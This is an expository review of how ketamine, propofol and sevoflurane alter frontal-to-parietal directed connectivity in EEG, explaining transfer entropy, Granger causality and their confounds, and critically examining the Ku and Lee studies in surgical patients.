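# How ketamine, propofol and sevoflurane disrupt communication between frontal and parietal cortex, and what this shows about consciousness

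## Three anaesthetics, and what it means to lose consciousness

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a person stops responding to commands and to surgery, and usually remembers nothing of the operation. Propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine can each produce it. Doctors inject propofol, the most widely used anaesthetic, into a vein. Sevoflurane is a vapour that patients inhale, and it belongs to the class of drugs that anaesthetists mainly use to keep patients anaesthetised during an operation. Ketamine dates from the 1960s and is also usually injected into a vein. At lower doses, doctors use it to treat pain and depression.

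The three drugs have different structures and act on different molecules in the brain, but enough of any one of them makes a patient stop responding. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Common brain processes of anesthetic induced unconsciousness identified* (2013), how such different drugs do this has been an open question since anaesthesiology began in the mid-nineteenth century. In *Disruption of frontal-parietal communication by ketamine, propofol, and sevoflurane*, Lee, Ku and colleagues (2013) looked for an answer in the communication between brain areas. They recorded electrical activity over the front and back of the head in 30 surgical patients who received ketamine, and re-analysed older recordings from nine patients on propofol and nine on sevoflurane. With all three drugs, the estimated influence of frontal cortex on parietal cortex fell after patients stopped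 responding, but the estimated influence of parietal on frontal cortex did not. Jamie Sleigh, an anaesthetist at the University of Auckland, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the paper would achieve "landmark status" if later work confirmed it.

Judging whether later work has done so requires some background, because the result makes the drugs seem more alike, and the phrase "loss of consciousness" seem more precise, than they are.

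### How each drug acts on neurons

Neurons signal to one another by releasing chemicals that bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell. GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid) is the brain's main inhibitory messenger, which means it makes the receiving neuron less likely to fire. Propofol strengthens GABA's effect at one type of receptor, GABA-A. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. In mice, propofol enlarged and prolonged the inhibitory currents there, and the cells fired less in response to excitatory input (Kordas, 2026, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*).

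Sevoflurane also strengthens GABA inhibition but is much less selective. In *Human neural correlates of sevoflurane-induced unconsciousness*, Palanca, Avidan and Mashour (2017) listed further effects on glutamate and acetylcholine receptors and on several ion channels. They noted that researchers had not yet identified which of these interactions causes unconsciousness.

Ketamine chiefly blocks the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. Akeju, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Electroencephalogram Signatures of Ketamine-Induced Unconsciousness*, explain why blocking this excitatory receptor excites the cortex. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors more effectively on fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit neighbouring cells, than on pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. The interneurons become less active and release less of the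 inhibitory messenger GABA, so the pyramidal neurons become markedly excited. Blood flow and glucose use in the brain increase. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, treat this account as an influential model, not settled fact. Imaging in mice, described by Kordas, gives some reason for that caution. At comparable depths of sedation, ketamine, propofol and isoflurane, a relative of sevoflurane, all lowered the overall activity of both excitatory and inhibitory cells, although with ketamine a subset of excitatory neurons became more active.

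Ketamine also doesn't fit the most obvious general explanation of anaesthesia, that the drugs work by activating the brain's sleep circuits. Isoflurane directly activates sleep-promoting neurons in the ventrolateral preoptic nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus. Ketamine suppresses that nucleus and activates wake-promoting ones, as Mashour and Hudetz (2017) explain in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics*. It also does not bind strongly to the GABA-A receptor or depress metabolism in the thalamus (Schroeder et al., 2016). Any effect that ketamine shares with propofol and sevoflurane is therefore of unusual interest.

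The contrast between the drugs is still not complete. Sevoflurane acts on NMDA receptors as well as GABA receptors, and both sevoflurane and ketamine act on HCN channels, which help set how excitable a neuron is. Chauhan and Khan report that animals lacking the HCN1 channel are less sensitive to ketamine's hypnotic effect. Sevoflurane and ketamine, at least, may therefore act partly through a shared molecular route.

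### What each drug does to the EEG

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at the scalp from the summed activity of large populations of cortical neurons. Researchers sort the waves by frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Slow and delta waves go up to about 4 Hz, theta from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to about 13, beta from about 13 to 25 or 30, and gamma above that.

Light sedation with propofol produces beta waves. At doses used for surgery, slow-delta waves spread across the whole scalp and a regular alpha rhythm concentrates over the frontal cortex. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* describes how the slow waves might interfere with brain function. Neurons fire only during a brief part of each slow wave and stay nearly silent for the rest. Because the slow waves in different cortical regions are not synchronized,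 the regions have few chances to be active together.

Sevoflurane produces much the same slow waves and frontal alpha rhythm (near 10 Hz) as propofol, along with a theta rhythm near 5 Hz. Palanca and colleagues report that frontal beta activity rises during sedation and persists when people stop responding, whereas frontal alpha does not reliably appear at that point and intensifies only at higher concentrations. So although the alpha rhythm is conspicuous during surgery, it is a poor marker of when a person on sevoflurane stops responding.

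Ketamine produces a different EEG pattern. Akeju and colleagues examined frontal recordings from 12 patients whose anaesthesia began with ketamine as the only hypnotic drug. In every patient, bursts of gamma activity at roughly 27 to 40 Hz alternated with slow-delta waves, while activity declined between about 10 and 24 Hz, where propofol's alpha rhythm appears. This "gamma burst" pattern lasted five or six minutes on average before giving way to steadier fast activity. Most of the patients had also received the sedative midazolam, the opioid fentanyl or both, so the recordings do not perfectly isolate ketamine's effects. In *Electroencephalographic slow wave dynamics and loss of behavioural responsiveness induced by ketamine*, Sleigh, Pullon and colleagues (2019) re-analysed recordings from 15 volunteers and described a similar pattern of fast and theta activity alternating with episodic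 slow waves.

Chauhan and Khan caution that researchers have characterised the pattern after a bolus, a single rapid injection that sharply raises the concentration in the blood, and that a slow infusion of the same average amount may not produce it. They add that patients remain unresponsive after the alternation has faded. Slow-delta activity is the one conspicuous rhythm that all three drugs increase at anaesthetic doses, but under ketamine it weakens within minutes while the patient still does not respond. This difference affects monitoring in the operating theatre. Monitors that reduce the EEG to a single depth score were designed largely for drugs that act on GABA. When an anaesthetist adds ketamine to propofol or a vapour, the score can stay high, or even rise, in a patient who is adequately anaesthetised.

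### Responding, experiencing and remembering

Most anaesthesia studies record loss of consciousness when a person stops obeying an instruction. *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* draws on a typical example, a Munich trial of 40 patients given sevoflurane or propofol. The investigators asked each patient to squeeze a hand every 30 seconds and recorded "loss of consciousness" when the squeezing stopped. They observed a loss of responsiveness, but the patient's experience may not have stopped at the same time.

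Paralysis can leave a conscious patient unable to respond. Anaesthetists have used muscle-relaxing drugs since the 1940s, and people often mistake the stillness of a paralysed patient for unconsciousness, as Boly and colleagues (2013) observe. In the isolated forearm test, the anaesthetist tightens a tourniquet around one arm before injecting the relaxant, so that the drug does not reach the hand and the patient can still squeeze. Some patients squeeze more than once when asked, though they otherwise appear unconscious. They have connected consciousness, meaning that they experience their surroundings. Across clinical studies of the test, a median of 37% of patients showed connected consciousness; Bonhomme and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, cite about 5% in patients tested after the insertion of a breathing tube. This wide gap suggests that the share depends heavily on the anaesthetic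 and on the timing of the test.

A patient may also fail to respond without being paralysed. Alkire and colleagues (2008) note that near the dose at which people stop responding, some anaesthetics block working memory, so a patient might hear a request and forget it before acting on it. They also describe a woman with large frontal lesions who showed no clinical response, although she was not under anaesthesia. When researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis, her cortex showed the same pattern of activity as a healthy person's would, so behaviour can badly mislead an observer.

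Disconnected consciousness is experience without awareness of the surroundings. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, place dreams under anaesthesia in this category and distinguish them from awareness of the operation. A patient on ketamine is the textbook example: she may lie with her eyes open, take in nothing of the operating theatre, and describe a vivid hallucination once she recovers. Mashour and Hudetz describe such a patient as still awake in several respects, but with the contents of her consciousness too disorganised for her to process her surroundings. Other drugs can also produce this state. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, a brain-imaging study, researchers used propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine to make 39 healthy male volunteers unresponsive, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most described experiences from the unresponsive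 period.

Strictly, unconsciousness is the absence of any experience, and it is the hardest of these states to establish. The nearest thing to an example is a volunteer who becomes unresponsive on propofol, recovers, and has nothing to report. Kordas describes an experiment in which people who became unresponsive on propofol or xenon gas had nothing to report afterwards, while people who were just as unresponsive on ketamine later recounted vivid experiences. But a person with nothing to report may have had an experience and forgotten it. Anaesthetics cause profound amnesia at doses well below those that stop people responding, and according to Bonhomme and colleagues, patients who squeeze a hand in the forearm test rarely remember doing so. The 12 ketamine patients in Akeju and colleagues' study also remembered nothing, but eight of them had received midazolam, which itself impairs memory.

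In the three-drug study, Lee and colleagues compared patients before and after the point they call loss of consciousness. A change at that point could accompany the loss of responsiveness, disconnection from the surroundings or the end of experience, and under ketamine experience may not have ended. Akeju and colleagues also note that other researchers had already found disrupted frontal-parietal connectivity in people who were awake on low doses of ketamine.

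### Influence between frontal and parietal cortex

Frontal cortex lies behind the forehead and takes part in planning, decision-making and voluntary action. Parietal cortex lies further back, beneath the crown of the head, and combines information from touch, vision and hearing into a sense of the body and its surroundings. Visual signals first reach the cortex at the very back of the head and then travel forward. Researchers therefore call the influence of posterior areas on frontal cortex "feedforward", and the influence of frontal cortex on parietal or other posterior areas "feedback". Some researchers prefer "bottom-up" and "top-down", which can be confusing because Mashour and Hudetz use "bottom-up" for the effect of the brainstem and hypothalamus on arousal.

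Scalp recordings do not measure such influence directly. Palanca and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "connectivity" besides physical wiring. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the signals from two areas, with no direction. It is high when frontal and parietal signals rise and fall together, even if the thalamus drives both and neither affects the other. Directed connectivity is a statistical estimate of how well the past of one signal predicts the future of another. It has a direction, but a hidden third source can also make it misleading, for instance by reaching frontal cortex a few milliseconds before parietal cortex. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one area on another. Estimating it requires an explicit model of the interacting areas or an experiment that disturbs one area and records the response in the other.

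Authors do not use these terms consistently. Lee and colleagues computed a form of directed connectivity (the next section gives the formula), but Bonhomme and colleagues, citing the result, call it a disruption of "effective connectivity". A reader who takes that phrase literally will think the study provides evidence about causes, which its method could not do. Even two measures of the same type can give different results. *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity* reports that ketamine did not change functional connectivity between frontal and parietal alpha waves as measured by coherence, the strength of correlation at a given frequency. Connectivity fell when measured by the phase lag index, which registers whether one wave consistently leads or trails the other.

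Researchers had reason to study feedback because work on vision had suggested that the first sweep of activity forward from visual cortex is not enough for a person to see something consciously, and that experience depends on later activity, when higher areas act back on lower ones. Palanca and colleagues add that connections running back from frontal cortex outnumber those running forward, and they link this feedback to the late part of the response in sensory neurons. Observations under anaesthesia fitted the idea. Primary sensory areas may keep responding to stimuli under propofol, as *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* notes, so the incoming signal can survive in a person who gives no sign of perceiving anything.

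The argument from vision supports a role for return signals, but these need not come from frontal cortex, because visual areas at the back of the brain also send signals back to one another. Palanca and colleagues themselves mention evidence for a "hot spot" for consciousness in posterior parietal cortex.

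## How the direction of influence is estimated from brain signals

To find out whether an anaesthetic weakens feedback, researchers have to separate feedback from feedforward activity in recordings that contain both. Most start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1956 definition, under which one signal is causal to another if the first signal's past improves prediction of the second. "Causal" here means only that prediction improves. Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011) used this definition in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity* to study patients given propofol or sevoflurane, whose recordings Lee and colleagues later re-analysed. Several formulas quantify the improvement in prediction, and the three-drug study used symbolic transfer entropy.

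### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined transfer entropy with the tools of information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a toss that always lands heads carries none. Transfer entropy from X to Y is the amount by which X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past already does:

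T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₙ₊₁, yₙ, xₙ) · log₂ [ p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ, xₙ) / p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ) ]

Here xₙ and yₙ are the present values, yₙ₊₁ is Y's next value, and the vertical bar means "given". The fraction compares the probability of Y's next value given the present values of both signals with its probability given Y's present value alone. If X adds no information about Y's next value, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. The sum runs over every combination of values, each weighted by how often it occurs. Schreiber's general formula allows several past values of each signal.

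Suppose that X is a series of fair coin tosses and that Y copies X's last value with 90% accuracy. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value, because it reflects earlier, unrelated tosses, so the uncertainty without X is 1 bit. Knowing X's last value reduces this to 0.469 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the difference, 0.531 bits. From Y to X it is zero, because nothing predicts a fair toss. If the copying accuracy drops to 60%, the transfer entropy from X to Y falls to 0.029 bits. This is a fall by a factor of 18, although accuracy above chance has fallen only by a factor of four, from 40 percentage points to 10. A percentage change in transfer entropy is therefore a poor guide to the percentage change in the underlying link.

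### From voltages to rank orders

An EEG voltage can take any value within a range, so no exact voltage recurs often enough for researchers to estimate its probability. Researchers using symbolic transfer entropy therefore keep only the order of successive values. Three values can stand in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. *Measuring the Coupling Direction between Neural Oscillations with Weighted Symbolic Transfer Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example 1.26, −0.45, 0.81. The second value is the smallest, the third is next and the first is the largest, so the symbol is 2-3-1. If two values are equal, *Identifying delayed directional couplings with symbolic transfer entropy* (Dickten and Lehnertz, 2016) ranks the earlier one first. The researcher slides a three-value window along both recordings and puts the resulting symbols into Schreiber's formula in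 place of the voltages. The three values need not be adjacent samples, and wider spacing makes the symbols reflect slower waves.

The method is fast and tolerates noise, but it discards amplitude, so a swing of one microvolt and a swing of a hundred produce the same symbol if their values fall in the same order. Li and colleagues gave larger swings more weight, and their version was more sensitive to coupling strength in simulations. Amplitude matters under anaesthesia because large slow waves are among the most conspicuous changes in the EEG.

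A reliable estimate also requires enough data. The formula uses the frequency of every combination of three symbols: the target's next symbol, its present symbol and the source's present symbol. Six possible symbols give 216 combinations, and Li and colleagues recommend having more samples than combinations. Ku and colleagues had far more, about 15,000 from each one-minute recording. Untergehrer, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Fronto-Parietal Connectivity Is a Non-Static Phenomenon with Characteristic Changes during Unconsciousness*, ranked five values at a time instead of three, which gives 120 symbols and about 1.7 million combinations. They had 2,000 samples from each volunteer and used a looser rule, which requires only more samples than symbols.

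When combinations are rare, chance coincidences look like predictability, and even two unrelated signals produce a positive transfer entropy. To estimate this bias, researchers cut the source signal into sections, rearrange them at random and repeat the calculation. They subtract the result and then divide by the uncertainty that remained about the target before the source came in. *Adrenergic Blockade Bi-directionally and Asymmetrically Alters Functional Brain-Heart Communication*, which applied the method to signals passing between brain and heart, gives the formula:

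normalised transfer = [ T(original data) − T(shuffled data) ] / H(Y's future | Y's past)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the target. Suppose the original data give 0.05 bits, the shuffled data give 0.03 bits and H is 0.8 bits. The difference is 0.02 bits, and dividing it by H gives a normalised value of 0.025, which means that the source accounts for 2.5% of the remaining uncertainty. Normalising makes recordings easier to compare, but the drug can also change H. If parietal activity became more regular and H halved, the same 0.02 bits would give a score twice as high.

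### Granger causality and partial directed coherence

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, applies Wiener's idea to the size of prediction errors. The researcher predicts Y from its own past with a linear equation, adds X's past to the equation, and compares the variance of the errors:

G(X→Y) = ln [ error variance without X / error variance with X ]

If X's past does not help, the ratio is 1 and G is zero. If it reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 1, G is 0.223. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proved that G is exactly twice the transfer entropy, in the same units, for signals that jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For other signals this relation may not hold, because transfer entropy also captures non-linear dependence.

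Granger causality (G) requires signals whose mean and variance stay constant, and EEG signals rarely meet this condition for long. In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia* (2012), Barrett, Murphy and colleagues therefore cut their recordings into two-second segments. One-second segments were often too short to fit the equations, and the signal's properties often drifted within four-second ones. Like transfer entropy, G tends to be positive in finite data even when there is no influence. To remove this bias, they paired frontal segments with posterior segments from different moments, which could not have influenced each other, and subtracted the average G of 1,000 such pairs. They also checked the procedure on simulated signals with a known G. Ketamine's alternation between gamma bursts and slow waves would make this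 method difficult to apply, and would be a bigger problem for any analysis that treats a whole minute as a single steady state.

A larger G need not mean a stronger influence. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) derives a formula for a linear system in which X influences Y but Y does not influence X. Leaving X out increases the error in predicting Y by a proportion R × (1 − r²), where R is the squared response of Y to a typical fluctuation in X, divided by the variance of Y's noise, and r is the correlation between X and Y. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while R stays the same, this increase becomes about 60% smaller. A drug that made frontal and parietal activity more alike could therefore lower the estimated influence without weakening the connection. R also grows with the variance of X, so a drug that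 enlarged frontal waves could raise the estimate even if each microvolt of frontal activity had the same effect as before.

Measures that compare only two signals can also mistake an indirect influence for a direct one. If area A influences B and B influences C, A's past signal will help to predict C even without a direct link. Partial directed coherence reduces this problem by fitting one linear model to all the channels at once and calculating, at each frequency, how much one channel contributes to another after allowing for the rest. Maksimow, Silfverhuth and colleagues (2014), in *Directional Connectivity between Frontal and Posterior Brain Regions Is Altered*, used a renormalised version, which makes strengths comparable between frequencies and between pairs of channels. Their model used 22 past values from each of 18 channels, so the equation for each channel had 396 coefficients, estimated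 from 5,400 samples. They cite earlier work in which analysing two channels at a time scrambled or even reversed the direction that a multichannel analysis had found.

Adding channels only partly solves the problem, because the model can account only for activity that the electrodes record, and they miss most thalamic activity. Extra channels also make genuine influence harder to detect. In Cattafesta and colleagues' analysis of brain scans from ten people at rest, the Granger measure was 39% below the estimated response when it accounted only for the receiving region's own activity, and 73% below when it also accounted for all the other regions.

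### The directed phase lag index

The directed phase lag index is based on phase, the point a wave has reached in its cycle, rather than on prediction. It is the share of samples in which the first of two waves is ahead of the second. A value of 0.5 means that neither wave leads on average. The undirected phase lag index is the absolute difference between the share of samples in which the first wave leads and the share in which it lags. If frontal alpha waves are ahead of parietal ones in 70% of samples and behind in 30%, the directed index is 0.7 and the undirected index is 0.4.

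A source that reaches both electrodes at the same time produces no phase difference, so *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) says the undirected index reduces false connectivity from common sources. Coherence can still be inflated by such sources, which may be why the two measures disagreed in *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity*. But a phase lead is weak evidence of influence, and because cycles repeat, the wrong signal can even appear to lead. A 10 Hz wave takes 100 milliseconds to complete a cycle, so a frontal wave that leads the parietal wave by 60 milliseconds looks as if it trails by 40.

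### How a false direction arises

A hidden common source can make one signal appear to drive another. Suppose a source Z produces a random series of zeros and ones, like coin tosses, and each value reaches signal X after one step and signal Y after two. X and Y don't influence each other, but Y's next value is always X's present value. The transfer entropy is therefore a full bit from X to Y and zero from Y to X, which looks like a perfect one-way connection.

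The same example shows how a drug could alter the estimate without changing any connection between X and Y. If Y followed Z with only 60% accuracy, the transfer from X to Y would drop to 0.029 bits. If the path from Z to X took three steps instead of one, Y would receive each value before X and the apparent direction of influence would reverse. The thalamus is an obvious candidate for Z.

Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient, but noted that both might be responding to an outside trigger. He proposed including a known common source among the conditions in the formula. The researcher has to record that source and choose the right delay. In the example, conditioning on Z's latest value removes none of the false transfer, while conditioning on the value one step earlier removes all of it. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation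 Entropy* (2014) reports that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links in branching networks.

**Volume conduction.** Brain tissue, skull and scalp conduct electricity, so one patch of cortex affects many electrodes at practically the same moment. Even without a delay, this can create a false direction of influence if one electrode is noisier than the other. For example, a frontal electrode might record a source cleanly while a parietal electrode records the same source plus an equal amount of random noise. Past frontal values then predict the source better than past parietal values do, so including them improves the prediction of parietal activity. If successive values of the source have a correlation of 0.9 and the researcher uses one past value from each channel, G is 0.29 from frontal to parietal and zero in the other direction, even though there is only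 one source and no communication between the regions.

Electrical noise can create an apparent influence that would disappear if the noise did. Muscles in the scalp and face are a common source of this noise, and they relax under anaesthesia. Ku and colleagues excluded stretches of recording in which muscle activity rose, which lowers this risk but does not remove it. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) warns that Granger estimates made directly from scalp channels can be unstable or spurious. Barrett and colleagues first reconstructed the activity of two regions deep in the midline of the brain. This reduces the mixing of signals from different regions, but some activity still leaks from one estimated region into another.

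An EEG channel records the difference in voltage between an electrode and a reference, so the choice of reference affects every channel. Ku and colleagues used a single electrode at the right ear as the reference. Any activity there appeared in their frontal and parietal signals at the same time. Maksimow and colleagues subtracted the average of the neighbouring electrodes, which emphasises local activity. They acknowledge that some researchers advise against this before fitting the kind of model they used, because it alters the correlations between channels. Untergehrer and colleagues subtracted the average of all electrodes. The three studies' results may differ partly because of these choices, regardless of the drugs' effects.

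Anaesthetics change the EEG's power spectrum, the amount of activity at each frequency, and the change varies across the head. Two signals with different spectra can yield a false direction of influence even if they are unrelated. Filtering may add to this problem. *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) lists it, along with volume conduction, as a cause of spurious direction in Granger analyses. Barrett and colleagues avoided most filtering by removing only mains hum, then calculating Granger causality at each frequency from models fitted to the otherwise unfiltered signals.

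Researchers may miss an influence between two signals if they test for it at the wrong time lag. Dickten and Lehnertz simulated a system in which X drove Y with a delay of ten steps. At the standard lag of one step, symbolic transfer entropy showed no dominant direction, regardless of the coupling strength or the length of the recording. At a lag of ten, the transfer was up to a thousand times larger than at other lags.

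Untergehrer and colleagues found that the best lag also changes with the state of the brain. In 15 volunteers they tried every lag from 25 to 250 milliseconds in steps of five. Frontal-to-parietal transfer peaked at 60 milliseconds when the volunteers were awake and at 40 when they were unresponsive on propofol. With the lag fixed at 60 milliseconds, a researcher would compare the peak of one curve with a point past the peak of the other and overstate the loss. (The peak itself was also lower under propofol.)

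One solution is to search for the best lag in each recording. *Accelerated Recovery of Consciousness after General Anesthesia* (Li, Hambrecht-Wiedbusch and Mashour, 2017), a study of rats, tried 50 lags for every ten-second window and kept the one with the highest transfer, separately for each direction. This search favours values that are high by chance, so the shuffled data need to go through the same search.

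### What surrogate data can rule out

Surrogate data are altered copies of a recording that keep some of its properties and destroy others. Ku and colleagues made 20 surrogates for each minute of EEG, keeping the power spectrum of every channel but randomising the phases, which broke any relation in timing between the front and back of the head. Transfer entropy in the surrogates should have been zero but was not, which confirmed that the spectra alone create some false influence. However, the changed spectrum does not explain their result, because this bias was about the same before and after the patients stopped responding and was smaller than the values from the real recordings.

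Comparison with the surrogates reveals much less about common sources and volume conduction. In the original recordings, frontal and parietal channels had a clearly positive correlation at zero delay, as expected if they shared sources or a reference. In the surrogates, that correlation averaged zero. Ku and colleagues had randomised each channel separately, which removed the shared activity along with any real communication, so the comparison could not show how much each contributed to the estimate. Shuffled sections and mismatched segments have the same limit, because they test only whether two signals are related in time, and a delayed common source can produce such a relation as easily as a real connection can. Ku and colleagues concede that their methods cannot distinguish a causal effect from a common input.

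### Dynamic causal modelling and the name "effective connectivity"

In dynamic causal modelling, the researcher builds a model of how the signals arise. She chooses a few brain areas, specifies which of them connect, and writes equations for the excitatory and inhibitory populations in each area and for how their activity would appear at the electrodes. A computer then searches for the connection strengths that best reproduce the recording while staying within plausible limits. The researcher can compare those strengths before and after a drug, or compare several wiring schemes, with a penalty for schemes that fit well only because they are complicated. Li and colleagues used similar equations to test their own measure. They generated artificial signals with a connection strength they had chosen, then checked whether the measure recovered it.

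The fitted connection strengths estimate causal influence only if the model is roughly right. If the model leaves out the thalamus, the effects of the thalamus may appear as a connection between frontal and parietal cortex. Comparing models does not solve this, because even the best of them may be wrong.

Ku and colleagues call both of their measures "effective connectivity", and Bonhomme and colleagues later used the same term for the three-drug result. Panachakel (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity*, cautions that a non-zero connectivity statistic does not prove a causal mechanism. The term is too strong because prediction is not a reliable measure of influence. A hidden source can produce a full bit of transfer entropy between signals that do not influence each other. In Cattafesta and colleagues' formula, the Granger measure approaches zero as the correlation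 approaches 1, even when the influence is strong. "Directed connectivity" is a safer name for transfer entropy, Granger causality and partial directed coherence, but even this name overstates what the directed phase lag index measures.

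## EEG studies of surgical patients under the three drugs

The idea that anaesthetics weaken feedback more than feedforward influence came from experiments on rats. For *Volatile anesthetics disrupt frontal-posterior recurrent information transfer at gamma frequencies in rat* (2005), Imas, Ropella and colleagues implanted electrodes in the visual, parietal and frontal cortex of six rats, which then breathed increasing concentrations of halothane or isoflurane, two anaesthetic vapours. The researchers flashed a light 60 times, once every five seconds, and calculated transfer entropy from the cortical responses. While the rats were conscious or lightly sedated, transfer entropy was about equal in the two directions. At concentrations that the researchers took to cause unconsciousness, it rose in both directions at 30 Hz and fell in both at 50 Hz. The fall was larger for feedback, especially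 between frontal and posterior cortex.

The hypothesis therefore began with an effect at 50 Hz, and the drugs had the opposite effect at 30 Hz. Ku and colleagues later cited these experiments as evidence that isoflurane selectively suppresses feedback, without mentioning the rise at 30 Hz. Their own analysis combined all activity between 0.5 and 55 Hz, so it did not test whether the 50 Hz effect also occurs in people.

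Lee, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *The directionality and functional organization of frontoparietal connectivity during consciousness and anesthesia*, gave propofol to ten healthy young male volunteers on two occasions. Unlike the rats, the volunteers had stronger feedback than feedforward influence when awake. The flashes shown to the rats may explain this difference as well as species does, because flashes drive activity forward from visual cortex. After a rapid injection of propofol, estimated influence fell sharply in both directions. Feedforward influence returned to its starting level while the volunteers were still anaesthetised. Feedback stayed low until they responded to a spoken command, and it had not fully recovered when they first opened their eyes.

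These different time courses are the most informative part of the volunteer study. A general loss of signal quality could lower both estimates, but it would not easily explain why one recovered well before the other in people who were still unresponsive.

### Propofol and sevoflurane in 18 patients

Ku and colleagues looked for the same change in surgical patients, with a second drug and more gradual dosing. At the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, they recruited 18 people aged 29 to 66, most having stomach surgery, and randomly assigned nine to propofol and nine to sevoflurane. They raised the dose every 20 seconds and told the patient every five seconds to open their eyes. They recorded loss of consciousness when the patient no longer did so.

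The team placed eight electrodes but used six in the analysis, four over frontal cortex and two over parietal cortex, which gave eight frontal-parietal pairs. For each stage, from waking to the recovery room, they selected one clean minute of EEG by eye. They estimated influence within each pair using symbolic transfer entropy and the evolution map approach, which measures how far a wave advances through its cycle in one second and how much that advance depends on the phase of the wave at the other electrode.

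In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the anaesthetic had no effect.

| Result in all 18 patients | Evolution map approach | Symbolic transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger direction when awake | Feedback | Feedback |
| Feedback under anaesthesia | Fell (p = 0.008) | Fell (p = 0.016) |
| Feedforward under anaesthesia | No significant change | Fell (p = 0.0001) |
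| Excess of feedback over feedforward | Shrank (p = 0.005) | Shrank (p = 0.03) |
| After recovery | No significant return | Excess of feedback returned |

The fall in feedforward influence fits the hypothesis poorly. With symbolic transfer entropy, it was statistically clearer than the fall in feedback. Feedback still fell more in absolute terms, so its excess over feedforward shrank. The "preferential inhibition" in the paper's title therefore refers to a larger fall in feedback, although feedforward influence also fell.

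Ku and colleagues suggest several reasons for the feedforward result. Anaesthesia may have disrupted the timing between the front and back of the head in general, or impaired networks within parietal cortex. The opioid remifentanil, given after the patients stopped responding, may also have reduced the sensory information reaching the cortex. Their protocol lists remifentanil with propofol but not with sevoflurane, and they describe similar results in the two groups, so the opioid probably does not explain the whole fall. The patients also received rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, which may have reduced electrical noise from scalp muscles soon after they stopped responding. A change in noise can alter the estimated direction of influence.

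The two measures also agree less well than Ku and colleagues imply in their summary. When they analysed each drug separately, the evolution map approach gave no significant results because patients varied too much. The evidence for each drug on its own comes from symbolic transfer entropy in nine patients. That measure showed a fall in feedback with both propofol (p = 0.017) and sevoflurane (p = 0.004). Feedback and feedforward communication had already become balanced during induction with sevoflurane, but with propofol they did so only after patients stopped responding. Ku and colleagues think the sevoflurane patients may have been more deeply sedated during induction.

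Feedback became dominant again in the recovery room, but it is unclear exactly when. Ku and colleagues analysed one minute of EEG from between the end of the anaesthetic and when patients opened their eyes, and found that the change was not yet significant. Their next recording came from the first five minutes in the recovery room, so feedback could have returned as patients began to respond or some minutes later. They left both recovery stages out of their main analysis because they could not separate the anaesthetic's effects from those of the surgery and the painkillers.

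### Ketamine in 30 patients

Ketamine was a harder test because it acts so differently on neurons and on the EEG. For the 2013 study, Lee and colleagues recorded 30 surgical patients at the same hospital. Blain-Moraes, Lee and colleagues re-analysed the recordings and described the procedure in *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity* (2014). The patients rested with their eyes closed for five minutes, then received 2 mg/kg of ketamine over two minutes. Every ten seconds, the researchers asked them to squeeze their right hand twice. On average, the patients stopped responding after 89 seconds, when they had received about 1.5 mg/kg. They had taken no other sedative by then, so these recordings isolate the effects of ketamine better than those by Akeju and colleagues.

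Lee and colleagues used normalised symbolic transfer entropy to measure feedback (frontal to parietal) and feedforward (parietal to frontal) influence. Feedback fell 26%, from 0.0074 when patients were awake to 0.0055 after they stopped responding under ketamine. Feedforward influence rose from 0.0041 to 0.0046, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The feedback values are small, meaning that past frontal activity accounted for only 0.74% of the remaining uncertainty about parietal activity before ketamine and 0.55% afterwards.

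On average, feedback exceeded feedforward influence by 80% before ketamine and still exceeded it by 20% afterwards, although Chauhan and Khan write that the drug abolished the dominance of feedback.

Feedback also varied widely between patients. Its standard deviation was 0.0030 before ketamine and 0.0027 after it, both larger than the average fall of 0.0019. If the values followed bell curves, a randomly chosen unresponsive patient would have stronger feedback than a randomly chosen awake one about one time in three. Comparing each patient with their own baseline makes a change easier to detect. A monitor based on this measure would probably need such a baseline too, because a single reading would not reliably distinguish the two states.

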